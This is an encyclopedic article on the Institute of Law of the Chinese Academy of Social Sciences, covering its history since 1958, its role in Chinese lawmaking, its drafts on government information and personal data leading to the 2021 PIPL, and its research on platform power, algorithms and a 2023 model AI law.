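# The Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences: its history and its research on internet, data and AI law

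## The Institute's founding and its place in Chinese lawmaking, 1958 to 2000

The Institute of Law (法学研究所) is the legal research body of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), an academy in Beijing that answers to China's central government. Its researchers publish scholarship, edit law journals, teach graduate students and advise the officials who draft Chinese laws. Since the early 2000s some of them have worked on personal data, online platforms and algorithms, and in 2023 a team led from the Institute published a draft artificial intelligence law for China.

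Mo Jihong, a constitutional lawyer, directs the Institute, according to *法学院简介*, the law school profile of the academy's university, UCASS. It lists 138 teachers, 71 of them full professors. These figures are only a rough guide to the Institute's size, because the school also draws on a sister Institute of International Law and took in the law school of another Beijing university.

### Founding and interruption

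In 1955 the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a Department of Philosophy and Social Sciences. CASS replaced that department as a separate academy in 1977, according to UCASS's *Milestones*.

The push for a law institute came from Dong Biwu, a jurist and a founder of the Chinese Communist Party. In February 1949 the Party had abolished the Nationalist government's entire legal code and told judges to follow Party policy wherever no new law yet existed, as the Beijing University jurist Chen Shouyi recounts in *A Review of Thirty Years of Legal Studies in New China*. The new state had courts but few laws, and little theory to explain them. At a conference on propaganda work in 1954, Dong noted that the Academy of Sciences had institutes of philosophy and history but none of law, and proposed that the state create one in due course. In 1956 he gave instructions for a twelve-year legal research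 plan, and the Institute formally opened in 1958. *董必武与中国法学事业* (Chen Chunlong and Shen Qizhi, 1991), an essay on Dong by two of the Institute's own researchers, presents the founding as the answer to his call for scholars to explain China's legal system on Marxist-Leninist principles.

Some accounts date the founding to 1957. Chen Huimei and Xie Yingxing (2024), in *中國大陸「文化大革命」時期的華文雜誌創刊號*, a library study of the first issues of an Institute journal, quote that year from the journal's website. The 1958 date is better supported, because Chou (1961) also gives it in *Organizational Questions on the Development of Legal Science in the CPR*, written for a Soviet journal barely three years after the event.

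Chou (Zhou Xinmin in today's spelling) also said the Party expected legal researchers to treat law as a weapon in the class struggle, to start from Party policy whichever law they studied, and to work under the leadership of the Party's committees. From autumn 1959, Institute staff went to the people's communes, the new collectives that merged farming, industry and local government, to do research and help local judicial bodies with practical problems.

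The Institute was founded at a bad time for legal scholars. In 1957 the Party had invited criticism and then, in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, turned on many of those who offered it. Zhang Youyu and Liu Han wrote in *中国法学四十年*, their 1989 survey of forty years of Chinese legal scholarship, that law suffered especially badly because people saw it as a political subject. One target was Yang Zhaolong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to Chen Jingliang's 1999 study of the period, *新中国法学研究中的若干问题*, Yang had argued that China needed detailed criminal and civil codes and that the state should let jurists use their expertise to write them. The national association for law and politics collected remarks by critics of the legal system in an internal volume, *政法界右派分子谬论汇集* (1957), whose editors accused the critics of plotting to bring back the old law. The Institute later took over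 research work for the association and helped edit its journal, *Zhengfa yanjiu* (Political and Legal Research).

According to Zhang and Liu, it then became dangerous to discuss subjects such as the presumption of innocence, equality before the law and the independence of the courts, although the last two were in the 1954 constitution. Researchers mostly explained the wording of existing rules. Chen Shouyi recounts that the Ministry of Justice and the cabinet's legal bureau both ceased to exist in 1959. Officials still occasionally invited experts to help with codes, and Chen Jingliang notes that the criminal code had gone through 33 drafts by October 1976. China did not enact a criminal code until 1979.

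The Cultural Revolution stopped the Institute's remaining work in 1966. Across the country, law teachers and researchers changed professions or went to the countryside for "reform", and libraries lost or burned their legal holdings.

### Revival after 1978

The Institute became part of CASS in 1977. In March 1978 it held a planning meeting and then sent two teams around the country to survey the state of legal research. In their report, the teams asked for *Zhengfa yanjiu* to return by the end of the year. A new journal, *Faxue yanjiu* (Chinese Journal of Law), followed, which needed approval from both the leaders of CASS and the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Chen Huimei and Xie Yingxing reprint the contents of its two trial issues, which were labelled "internal publication". In the first, the editors admitted that legal research had in effect come to a complete halt, and one contributor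 called on colleagues to break into the forbidden zones. The journal launched publicly in April 1979. A second journal, for foreign law in translation, began the same year and was renamed *Global Law Review* in 2001, according to 外国法译评's notice of the change, *更改刊名启事*.

Li Buyun, later one of the Institute's best-known legal theorists, wrote in the 1979 trial issue about how Mao's "two types of contradictions" turn into each other. Mao had distinguished conflicts with enemies, which called for dictatorship, from conflicts among the people, which called for persuasion. Chen Shouyi blames confusion between the two for the excesses of 1957. Zhang Youyu, the senior figure of the revival, supervised doctoral students in constitutional law at the Institute. According to UCASS, the CASS graduate school was among the first six institutions in China that could award doctorates in law. Zhang also explained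 the reasons and principles behind Hong Kong's post-1997 constitution to foreign readers in the Journal of Chinese Law's *Symposium on the Hong Kong Basic Law* (1988). UCASS names Wang Jiafu first among the scholars who have lectured to the Politburo, the Party's leading body.

Legal publishing recovered quickly. Zhang and Liu count 641 law titles published in China from 1949 to 1966, and 2,141 in the ten years before they wrote. They also report that the legislature had begun asking scholars for opinions and materials and involving them in drafting laws. Yang Zhaolong had asked for much the same thing in 1957.

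### How a Chinese law is made

China's national legislature has two tiers. The National People's Congress has about 2,950 delegates and meets once a year, while its Standing Committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months (Wei, 2022, *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC*). Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023, China Daily's English text), the full Congress makes the basic laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions. The Standing Committee makes the other laws and may also amend parts of the basic laws.

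A law usually starts as an entry in a legislative plan, the published list of laws that the State Council (China's cabinet) or the legislature intends to work on. The body that then drafts the bill may be a government agency with an interest in the subject or the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional staff. The Commission has more than 200 unelected employees, who also write the Standing Committee's legislative plans and propose amendments to pending bills, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a guide on a specialist website that Wei founded. A Chinese scholar called them "invisible legislators", a phrase used in the title of an earlier article on the site, *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (2018). They work full time, include more legal experts than the staff of any other part of the Congress,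 and are probably the most useful people for an outside scholar to know.

A bill then normally goes through three readings. China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026) describes the procedure for each session. Members receive the bill seven days ahead. The sponsor explains it to the full meeting, and members discuss it in groups. Specialist committees give their opinions, and the Constitution and Law Committee then considers the text as a whole. The legislature can publish the draft for comment between readings.

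The 2023 revision of the Legislation Law took about four and a half months from first reading to presidential order, according to NPC Observer's dates. The Standing Committee read the bill at the end of October 2022 and again in late December, and opened a 30-day public consultation after each reading. Because this was a basic law, the final round went to the full Congress, which met from 5 to 13 March 2023. The presidential order came out on the last day of the meeting.

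### Where scholars enter

Scholars can contribute at each of these stages, but the early ones matter most because a bill already has a structure and an official sponsor by its first reading. Before a topic is on any plan, a researcher can write an internal report, a confidential paper for leaders or ministries. Li Lin, a former director of the Institute, has written more than 60, according to an author biography at The Portobello Bookshop. Scholars can also lecture to leaders in person, as Li did to the Politburo in 2003.

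Once officials have decided to prepare a law, they commission studies. They may also receive an expert draft, which is the full text of a proposed law written by scholars, with or without an official commission. An expert draft has no legal force, but it gives officials finished wording that they can copy, cut or ignore. During the readings, scholars attend consultation meetings and comment on the published text.

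The model for much of this came from a group that included people from well outside the Institute. In October 1986, fourteen scholars, legislative staff and officials formed the Administrative Legislation Research Group to advise the Legislative Affairs Commission. China then had very little administrative law, the field that governs what officials may do to citizens. The group translated foreign statutes and wrote working drafts, and in 1989 China enacted the Administrative Litigation Law, which lets people sue government bodies. *Administrative Law Scholarship and the Emergence of an Administrative Litigation System*, a research project on the group at the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, credits the group's work with making the law possible. The project also aims to challenge the members' own account of that work. Such caution is sensible with any account of scholarly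 influence in China, because most come from the scholars concerned.

The Institute's constitutional and administrative law section described itself in a profile, *中国社会科学院法学研究所宪法行政法室及学者简介*, which survives on the public law website 公法评论. Judging by the events mentioned in it, the profile dates from the late 1990s, when the section had eight researchers. According to the profile, its members had over the years helped draft or advised on more than a hundred laws and regulations, including the constitution, the Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macao, the Martial Law and the Administrative Litigation Law. The figure refers to laws and regulations in the Chinese text, but to occasions in the English version beside it. Both versions combine drafting with consultation, so a single meeting may count as much as a year's work on a text.

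The biographies in the same profile show more clearly how a researcher's specialism could lead to advising an agency and then to drafting law. Mo Jihong, the present director, was then an associate professor whose fields included emergency and disaster law. The State Seismological Bureau made him its legislative adviser, and he took part in drafting the law on earthquake prevention and disaster reduction, though the profile does not attribute any particular clause to him. His colleague Zhou Hanhua worked on government regulation and state compensation, and later led the writing of an expert draft on personal data.

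Some of the Institute's scholars became officials themselves, so the people who received its reports included former colleagues. Wang Shuwen, a constitutional lawyer with a Moscow degree and a former director of the Institute, sat on the Standing Committee in the 1990s and was a vice-chairman of its Law Committee, so he could vote on laws as well as advise on them. China Vitae, a database of official careers, lists Xia Yong as the Institute's deputy director from 1998 and its director from 2002 to 2004. He later became deputy director of the State Council's Legislative Affairs Office, on the government side of lawmaking. Xin Chunying started as a researcher at the Institute in 1981, ran its centre for Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan law, and became deputy director and secretary in 2001. She later joined the Party's Central Committee. (Carnegie Council's *Xin Chunying* calls her the Institute's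 director, which does not match China Vitae's list.)

### Influence and independence

The Institute belongs to the state, works largely on state-funded projects and operates under Party leadership. UCASS promises that its law school will keep to "the correct political direction". The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Work Report* (2026) likewise places the legislature's work for the year under "the strong leadership of the Party Central Committee". Scholars who want to change a bill are therefore dealing with officials who answer to the same Party leadership as they do.

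This closeness arguably helps. It gives researchers access to drafts, officials and practical information that outsiders lack, and Zhang and Liu thought that taking part in legislation had made their colleagues' scholarship better as well as more useful. In the case of the earthquake law, for example, an agency with a technical problem needed an expert in disaster law, and the Institute had one.

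People close to the Institute have also made the opposite case. In the same survey, Zhang and Liu admitted that some scholars, remembering the earlier campaigns, were still wary of sharp questions that legal research ought to address. Chen Jingliang went further, arguing that legal scholarship had become an appendage of politics between 1957 and 1966, and that scholars should keep a critical distance from the present and stop taking their cues from leaders. Hu Shuijun (2008), in *《法学研究》三十年*, surveyed three decades of legal theory in the Institute's journal and found that its topics responded to domestic policy and the international situation: human rights around 1991, the market economy around 1994, and the rule of law around 1997. A journal that follows the agenda so closely can contribute much to a reform already under way, but it is less likely to start a debate that the leadership does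 not want.

The Institute's journal printed Chen's essay, which shows some openness to criticism, but the campaigns he attacked were forty years old and the Party had long since disowned them. It is much harder to establish whether Institute scholars were as blunt about bills then before the legislature, because such criticism would naturally have gone into internal reports, which are confidential.

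## Drafting rules on government information and personal data, 2001 to 2021

Around 2000 the Chinese government began to promote "informatization", its term for bringing information technology into government and the economy. The information industry ministry was the main internet regulator, but other agencies soon claimed authority over online news, audio-visual services and web security. In 2001 the State Council re-established a National Informatization Leading Group under Premier Zhu Rongji to coordinate these agencies, according to Gao's *Data Regulation with Chinese Characteristics*.

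The group needed lawyers because it had very little law to work with. Gao describes the internet rules of the 1990s as low-ranking, piecemeal and concerned only with hardware. They did little to settle the questions informatization raised, such as whether an electronic signature was valid, who could see government records, and what an agency or company could do with a person's data. The group therefore had an executive arm, the State Council Informatization Office, and a committee of expert advisers. An official progress report, *中国信息化发展报告2006* (2006), lists legislation among the foundations of the programme.

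A law on electronic signatures came first, in 2004. The Institute's Zhou Hanhua, an administrative lawyer, was closely involved in the next two projects.

### Opening government records

The Open Government Information Regulations require agencies to disclose information promptly and accurately, and let people request records they need for their work, daily life or research. As a State Council regulation, they did not need a vote in the legislature. In *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), an interview with DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Zhou recalls that "we drafted" them in 2008. But the State Council issued them on 5 April 2007 and they took effect on 1 May 2008, according to Ge Hong's *中国における個人情報保護に関する立法の動向* (2009), a two-part Japanese study of Chinese data protection proposals. Zhou does not explain who "we" were, so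 the interview does not show how much of the text came from the Institute.

Chinese employers, schools and government departments keep a personal file, or *dang'an*, on each individual. It can record class background, party membership, relatives abroad and other people's assessments of the person's character. The state owns the file, and the person it describes had no right to see or correct it. According to Ge, the drafters agreed that people needed these rights but thought they belonged in a law on personal data, not in a regulation on openness. The drafters settled for a narrower clause, Article 25, which lets people request their own records on taxes and fees, social security and health care, and apply to have errors corrected.

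Openness also created a new risk, because government records contain many details about private individuals. Li Jianxin (2012) compared the rules of the mainland, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao in *中國內地與台港澳行政公開與個人信息保護制度研究* and found that disclosure and the protection of personal information were often in tension in practice. Zhou gives this as one reason China also needed a data law.

### The expert draft of 2005

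In 2003 the Informatization Office commissioned the Institute to study the subject, and Zhou led the team. Over two years the team translated the data protection laws of 18 countries, the OECD's guidelines and the European Union's 1995 directive. The directive restricted transfers of Europeans' data to countries without adequate protection, which mattered to China because it wanted to attract outsourcing work.

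The expert draft was ready by January 2005, when the People's Daily interviewed Zhou. The blog post *China introduces privacy law* (2005) reproduces the article, in which Zhou said the law would protect phone numbers, home addresses, medical files and job details, whether or not people thought of them as private. Schools would need approval before installing cameras. Zhou expected the draft to go on the legislative agenda soon.

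The draft had six chapters and covered both government agencies and "other personal information handlers", meaning companies, organisations and individuals. According to Ge's account of its articles, any business that handled personal information as its main activity, or for profit, needed a licence. Every other non-government handler had to register before it began collecting. Regulators at national, provincial, city and county level would review the applications, and could inspect premises, seize property and freeze assets. The EU directive had a similar notification duty but allowed exemptions for low-risk processing. Zhou's team allowed none, because it feared that exemptions would turn the system into a formality.

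Ge thought this was a mistake because regulators would spend their time on paperwork and have little left for catching abuses or helping victims. Ge also thought such strong powers could lead to abuse in a country where officials often went beyond what the law allowed.

The draft placed lighter duties on government agencies than on companies. Agencies also had to register, but nobody would review their registrations, and they did not have to tell people why they were collecting data about them. The team argued that administrative law already bound agencies more tightly than civil law bound companies. Ge was unconvinced and thought this argument assumed that officials do not make mistakes. Ge thought the draft's best feature was a general right to see the records the government held about oneself, not just those on taxes, social security and health. In principle, this right could cover the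 *dang'an*. The team did not mention these files directly, and Ge suspected that it was afraid of alarming senior leaders.

### Why the draft stalled

The team published its work as books in 2006, and in June the Institute held a conference on the proposed law. The audience included officials from the legislature, the State Council and the central bank, as well as staff from Microsoft, Visa and Intel. According to the second part of Ge's study, there was broad support for having a law, but company representatives worried that heavy regulation would interfere with their business.

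In 2008 a government restructuring abolished the Informatization Office and moved its work to a bureau in the new Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the draft lost its sponsor. The legislature did not schedule a personal information law in its plan for 2008 to 2013, and in a closing note it told the departments concerned only to keep studying the idea.

Zhou gives the restructuring as the first reason for the delay. His second is that technologies such as cloud computing and big data had not yet caused as many problems as they did later. That is true, but there were already some problems with personal data by 2005. The newspaper article from that year opened with a man who kept getting sales calls from furniture sellers and removal firms because he had bought a flat.

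A third reason, which Zhou does not mention, was probably that the draft's European model did not suit the entrepreneurial economy that China wanted. Treacy and Abrams (2008) reported in *A privacy law for China* that they had been told the draft was "no longer in favour" for this reason. Both worked for Hunton & Williams, an international law firm that had been discussing the law with Chinese experts for three years. They do not name their informant, and a firm with corporate clients may have welcomed this explanation. But it fits what the companies had said in 2006, and it would explain why no other ministry took up the draft. Ge adds a political difficulty, namely that rights to see and correct records could clash with existing institutions.

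### Partial rules, and an argument about who should regulate

Lawmakers dealt with the worst abuses one at a time. In February 2009 they amended the Criminal Law so that staff in government, finance, telecoms, transport, education or health care could go to prison for up to three years for selling personal data obtained at work. Critics pointed out that the amendment did not cover people in other industries. In 2012 the NPC Standing Committee adopted a decision on protecting online information. Rules for telecoms and internet companies took effect in September 2013, and a revised consumer law in March 2014. Wang Shufang (2014) described these last two measures in *中国個人情報保護法の構想* and thought their clauses on personal data belonged in a single general law. Zhou later judged that the partial rules were either confined to one sector or too general to apply.

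Li Honglei, another administrative lawyer at the Institute, took up the wider question of who should regulate the internet. In *论互联网的规制体制*, published in the first issue of Global Law Review in 2014, he argued for a mixed system because governments and industry bodies each have weaknesses as regulators. Governments are slow, often know too little about the technology, and have no authority beyond their borders. Industry bodies have the knowledge and can change their rules quickly, but they are reluctant to punish their own members and tend to neglect everyone else's interests. Li therefore wanted industry associations to make and enforce more of the rules, with the state supervising how they were set up and checking their results. The state could also encourage them by making clear that it would step in if they did nothing.

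China did not yet have such associations. Strict registration rules limited the number of associations, and the existing ones were bureaucratic and had hardly any members who represented ordinary users. Li proposed easier registration, more outside members and a formal procedure for consulting associations before major decisions.

Li criticized the government just as directly, and one of the Institute's own journals printed the criticism. He wrote that many decisions were made jointly by several Party and state bodies, which could leave none of them really responsible. In his view, regulators relied on short campaigns and spent too much effort on political speech and too little on pornography, false advertising and viruses. He also thought the police had too large a role in controlling content, and he noted that the powers of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet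 regulator, rested on an unpublished internal document.

In August 2014 the State Council formally delegated the regulation of online content to the CAC, giving the agency the kind of public mandate Li had called for, though nothing connects the decision to his article. In other respects policy went against his advice. That February the leadership had created a new group on cybersecurity and informatization, headed by Xi Jinping, with its office at the CAC. Li had warned that a single regulator in charge of both the internet's technology and content could threaten the free flow of information.

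### The law of 2021

The death of Xu Yuyu in 2016 brought personal data back onto the agenda. Xu, a young woman from a poor family who had just won a university place, died after fraudsters used her personal information to cheat her out of her tuition money. The first draft of China's new general civil law rules, published that June, did not mention personal information, but the second draft, in November, did. In *个人信息保护的法律定位*, Zhou (2020) attributes the change to Xu's case.

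The Institute was no longer the only group proposing a personal information law to lawmakers. Zhang and Ge (2019), in *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, offered a competing text from Renmin University, another leading centre of legal research in Beijing. The legislature published its own first draft in October 2020 and a second in April 2021. According to the official text, the Standing Committee adopted the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) on 20 August 2021, and it came into force on 1 November.

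The Personal Information Protection Law contained very little of the Institute's 2005 draft, according to DigiChina's editor Graham Webster, who translated the law with a colleague (Creemers and Webster, 2021, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*). In his introduction to a later forum, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Webster writes that law and technology had changed so much by the late 2010s that the old draft was no longer usable. Zhou, by contrast, stresses what the two efforts had in common.

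A comparison of the provisions mostly supports Webster. The PIPL does not include the system of licences and registration that was the core of the 2005 draft, and it has no general requirement to register before collecting data.

The rules on sending data abroad also changed. Under Article 48 of the draft, a company could transfer data unless a regulator intervened to protect national security or another major state interest, to meet a treaty obligation, or because the destination offered too little protection. Under the PIPL, the company has to qualify first, for example by passing a CAC security assessment or signing a standard contract. Some of the researchers had wanted Article 48 as a countermeasure to Europe's restrictions, and the PIPL similarly lets China take reciprocal measures against countries that discriminate against it over data protection.

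The EU directive gave special protection to sensitive data, including information about health, sex life, political opinions, religion and union membership. Zhou's team left this category out of its draft. It worried that a Chinese list with political and religious items might conflict with the constitution's commitment to Party leadership, while a list without them would attract criticism from abroad. Lawmakers later included a section on sensitive information in the PIPL. Its examples include religious belief, health, biometric data, financial accounts and location, but not political opinions or union membership.

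Some of the draft's framework survived in the PIPL. It too covers government and business in a single law with separate provisions for state bodies, but these bodies must now normally tell people what they are doing with their data. The PIPL also uses the draft's term "personal information handler" (个人信息处理者), whereas European law distinguishes controllers from processors. China's Civil Code uses "handler" too, although it was first drafted with "controller". This suggests that the vocabulary of 2005 lasted, but it does not prove that anyone copied it from the Institute. The idea of a single law for both sectors could equally have come from Europe.

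Zhou's account does not really contradict this, because he does not claim that the wording survived. He says the two efforts were similar in that the central leadership drove both, both responded to real harms, and experts worked alongside officials.

His later ideas may have had more effect than his old draft. In the 2020 article Zhou argued that control over personal information should be a new public-law right that the state protects through regulation, and that it did not fit among traditional civil-law rights. Wang Qinghua (2022), a law professor at Beijing Normal University, reads the PIPL this way in *个人信息权的体系化解释*. The law cites the constitution as its basis, but it refers only to "rights and interests" in personal information, which leaves room for other readings. Zhou was also only one of several scholars who favoured a public-law approach.

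### Giving companies their own reasons to comply

By 2018 Zhou had a different answer to the problem the licences were meant to solve. He called it incentive compatibility (激励相容), meaning that a data law should give companies their own reasons to protect personal information. Zhou still considered penalties necessary, but he thought a company should also see good data protection as part of its reputation and growth. He argued that if the law is too rigid, companies will either get around it or miss chances to grow.

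In the interview, held while the PIPL was still in draft, he gave three examples of how it applied the principle. Companies must audit their own compliance, but they decide when to do so and what to focus on. Regulators demand stricter audits, for instance by an outside firm, only where they find improper or high-risk activity. Companies must also assess the risks before they send data abroad or handle sensitive information. The law lists the situations that require an assessment and what it must include, but lets companies choose the method. The largest platforms must set up independent supervisory bodies and publish regular privacy reports, also with much discretion over how they do so. *千呼万唤始出来* (2021), by Duan Zhichao and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, reports that the platform duties were new in the second draft.

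This differs greatly from the 2005 draft, although that draft also included a promise to transfer some regulatory functions to industry bodies over time. It also differs from Li's proposal. Li wanted associations to regulate their members collectively and explicitly excluded a company's control of its own conduct from his system, whereas Zhou's examples depend on such control.

The obvious objection is that flexible duties are hard to enforce. An official can easily check whether a company has registered, but judging whether its audit looked at the right things takes time and expertise. Zhou says that Chinese enforcement suffers from too few resources, too little capability, inaction and abuse of power. His evidence that the principle works comes mainly from companies like Alibaba, which can afford elaborate procedures and whose practices have been adopted in national standards. That may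 show that large companies take the subject seriously, but it also means that they help write the standards they are judged by. Smaller firms have less money for such procedures and less of a reputation to protect.

Companies did not necessarily welcome the freedom either. The US-China Business Council complained in its *Comments on the Draft Personal Information Protection Law* that vague wording on which foreign businesses the law covered made it difficult to tell what compliance would involve. Still, the 2005 registration system would have been no easier to run, for the reasons Ge gave.

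### Data at home and decisions by algorithm

The PIPL requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle large volumes of personal information to store that information in China. The Council asked lawmakers to delete this rule in its comments on the second draft, which it sent in May 2021 on behalf of more than 240 member companies. It argued that the rule was inconsistent with European and Californian law, would hold back industry and would make security worse, and that the volume of data was a poor measure of risk.

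Zhou accepted that such rules were a problem but blamed a lack of trust between countries. He pointed out that the EU had struck down its data transfer agreement with the United States, and that the US government had pressed Chinese companies such as TikTok to keep American users' data in America. He proposed an international agreement on the flow of information, like those for labour and capital. He also doubted that a completely separate "China model" of data protection was possible, since every country faced similar problems. These arguments do not answer the Council's point about security, which would apply equally to American and Chinese storage rules.

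Zhou was more tentative about automated decisions, where software sets a price or assigns a job without a person deciding. Chinese users had complained about apps charging customers different prices, and delivery riders had complained about algorithms' demands on them. The draft PIPL required such decisions to be transparent and fair. Zhou thought the law should stop at principles for the time being and let regulators and companies work out the details. He admitted that most legal researchers lacked the technical knowledge to specify how to test a deep learning system for fairness or explain its results. He was sure that more detailed AI rules would come, but left open whether China should first learn from practice or go straight to an AI law, as the EU was then attempting.

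Lawmakers went slightly further than he had suggested. The final text was adopted ten weeks after the interview appeared. It singled out price discrimination against individual customers, as Duan and colleagues note in *聚光灯下的新篇章*, their commentary on the law. Two years later Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, wrote in the DigiChina forum that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet enforced the provisions on automated decisions.

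## The Cyber and Information Law Research Office and its work on platforms, algorithms and AI, to 2023

Zhou Hanhua and Li Honglei came to internet law from administrative law. The Institute also has a unit devoted to the field, the Cyber and Information Law Research Office (the Office). The Institute does not appear to have published the Office's founding date, so its members' job titles are the best evidence of its history.

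### Origins and staff

The earliest dated reference to the Office is from November 2015, when the news site Huanqiu introduced its contributor Chen Xinxin as director of the Institute's Media Law and Information Law Research Office. This was probably the present Office under an earlier name, because the subjects overlap, but no known document confirms this. Chen's interests included the media, human rights theory, constitutional review and the coordination of Hong Kong and mainland law.

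The Office's present name appears in an undated article by Zhou Hui, *技术、平台与信息* (Technology, Platforms and Information), which lists him as deputy director. He still had that title in May 2024, when he contributed to Yang Jianjun and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a set of short essays on whether China needed an AI law. It is unclear who directed the Office in those years or how many people worked there. Authors' affiliations do not reliably identify the Office's output, since Zhou Hui listed a different CASS body, a research centre on cultural law, as his affiliation on a 2025 paper.

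The Office's researchers were among many in China working on internet law. In *网络法领域论著分析*, Wuhan University Library (2021) counted 3,786 papers on the subject in leading Chinese journals by December 2020, with faster growth after 2015. Wuhan University had produced 198 of them. Officials who wanted advice on platforms or algorithms therefore had many specialists to choose from.

### Private power

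Zhou Hui's central idea is that companies can hold power over people much as a state does. Lawyers have traditionally distinguished the state's public power, which the law must authorise and limit, from everyone else's private rights, such as owning property and making contracts. Under that division, an online marketplace and a person selling phone cases on it are legal equals.

In his article, Zhou Hui argues that some private rights have turned into private power (私权力). Occasionally this happens because a statute gives a company authority or an agency delegates a task to it. More often, he thinks, it happens because the company has an advantage over other private parties in one of three areas.

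- **Technology.** A company that writes the software decides what its users are able to do. If an app has no button for appealing against a decision, for example, the user cannot appeal within the app, whatever the law provides.
- **Control of a platform.** The owner of a place where buyers and sellers meet can decide who enters and on what terms.
- **Information.** The company can see what everyone on the platform does, while each user sees little more than their own dealings. It can use this knowledge to predict how people will behave, and they have no comparable knowledge of the company.

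Zhou Hui then distinguishes three forms of private power: rules, nudges and interventions. His example of the first is Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, which in effect acts as lawmaker, judge and enforcer for its sellers. Sellers who want to reach Taobao's customers have to accept its rules and cannot negotiate them. If a customer complains that a product is fake, Taobao decides whether the seller has broken a rule, and can then remove the listing, move the shop down the search results or close it. The seller may eventually win in court, but will have lost income in the meantime.

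All three advantages contribute to this result. Sellers accept the rules because the customers are on the platform, Taobao detects breaches because it holds the sales records, and its software applies the penalty at once. Nudges, such as a default setting or the order of a list, steer users without forbidding anything. Interventions presumably cover more direct acts, such as blocking an account.

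Zhou Hui adds a third category, private power, to the traditional pair of public power and private rights, because neither of those suits a company in Taobao's position. If lawyers treat Taobao's authority as an ordinary private right, they overlook the seller's dependence on the company. If they treat it as public power, Taobao would need legal authority for each decision, much as a government agency does, although it is a business with its own property and interests. Users need protection from both the state and the company, and the company may need protection from the state.

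He explained what this meant for regulators in *双重秩序视角下的网络平台监管及其制度完善* (2024), which describes two orders that operate on a platform at once, a "legal order" of legislation and a "platform order" of the company's own rules. As the legal order became stricter, he wanted regulators to restrain public and private power evenly, give platforms reasons to take part in regulation, and be cautious about adjusting platforms' internal rules once minimum legal standards were met. This resembles Zhou Hanhua's principle of incentive compatibility and goes further than Li Honglei's plan for industry associations, because it accepts individual companies as rule-makers.

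### What the theory implies for algorithms

An algorithm that ranks shops or assigns deliveries can work as both a rule and a nudge. It can also be harder to challenge than a written rule, because the people affected may never learn that it has changed. If Zhou Hui is right, consent to data collection is not enough to protect them. A delivery rider might agree to share her location with an app and still have no say in how the app uses it to set her deadlines. The law would have to regulate the decision itself, for instance by requiring an explanation or a way to appeal.

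The three terms are also useful when a government agency relies on an algorithm. Hao Zhibin (2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制*, argued that lawyers should then consider private rights, public power and private power together. An agency that buys a company's software to help decide who receives a benefit is exercising public power, but the supplier may hold some of the real control. Hao also noted that scholars disagree about what "algorithmic power" means, and that some equate the algorithm with the power.

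One serious objection is that existing law already covers the problem. Taobao's rules are harsh mainly because sellers have few other places to go. If several marketplaces of similar size competed for sellers, they could treat the rules as contract terms and leave if they were bad. On this view, the private power Zhou Hui describes is market dominance, which China's competition law already addresses, and courts can refuse to enforce unfair standard terms under contract law. Chen Canqi (2023), in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制*, accepted that platforms hold a new kind of social power but listed capital among its sources, along with technology and data. Chen's remedies included stronger antitrust enforcement, special duties for "gatekeeper" platforms, and new rights for individuals.

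The objection is only partly convincing. Competition law protects markets, and it does little to help a rider whose app has four rivals that all use similar software. Courts can strike out an unfair term under contract law, but a ranking formula is not usually a term of the contract. The concept of private power describes these cases better than dominance does.

The theory's weakness is that it gives regulators no clear threshold for deciding who should have extra duties. Almost every bank, employer and shop knows things that its customers or staff do not. Competition law has measures for this, such as market share, while Zhou Hui's three advantages are matters of degree. He uses competition law himself when the problem is the structure of a market. In *中国人工智能算力产业发展的规制困境及其解决路径* (2025), he and Yan Wenguang warned that the high cost of computing power for AI could create monopolies, and proposed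 antitrust rules as the remedy.

Others have questioned how strong this power is and whether "private" is the right word for it. Qiu Yaokun (2023), in *法社会学视角下的算法规避及其规制*, studied how people evade algorithms by staying out of their reach, adapting to their criteria or feeding them confusing signals. Qiu concluded that evasion limits algorithmic power, but that the power remains effective overall because most people do not evade it. Qiu also concluded that regulators should tolerate the more complex kinds of evasion. Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun (2026), in *数字权力的"第三领域"属性*, objected to sorting digital power into public and private because this makes it look like old power with new tools. They proposed treating it as a "third realm" with its own logic. That may better describe the overlap between platforms and governments, but a court would still have to decide whether to apply the rules for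 agencies or those for companies.

### The 2021 book and the ethics review project

Zhou Hui, Xu Jiujiu, Zhu Yue and others turned to AI more broadly in a 2021 book, *人工智能治理：场景、原则与规则* (AI Governance: Scenarios, Principles and Rules). The title reflects a practical approach that puts the uses of AI before general principles and legal rules.

Other scholars have cited at least one passage of the book, on the meaning of AI safety. In the 2024 essays, Yang Jianjun, a law professor in Xi'an, cited it for the view that safety includes at least technical safety, robustness, harmlessness, non-maliciousness, prevention, protection and integrity. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security, which helps to explain why the list covers both accidents and attacks. Yang compared the list with the definition in a 2023 white paper on AI safety standards, which also included transparency,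 explainability, fairness and privacy. Such broad definitions are a reasonable start for research but difficult to enforce, because although engineers can test whether a system withstands an attack, its "harmlessness" depends on what counts as harm and who decides.

The Office's next major project studied how far China had built a system for reviewing and regulating the ethics of AI. In an ethics review, a committee examines research or a product for ethical risks before it goes ahead. CASS supported the project as a "major national condition research project". The project's name appears on the title page of the Model AI Law, the expert draft that the group released in August 2023 (DigiChina, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, 2023).

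The project's title suggests a survey of existing practice, but the group does not seem to have published its method or findings, or said whom it consulted. The project's visible result is the draft law, which would require companies to have an ethics review system before they could obtain certain AI permits. The draft does not show whether the group had found that such systems worked.

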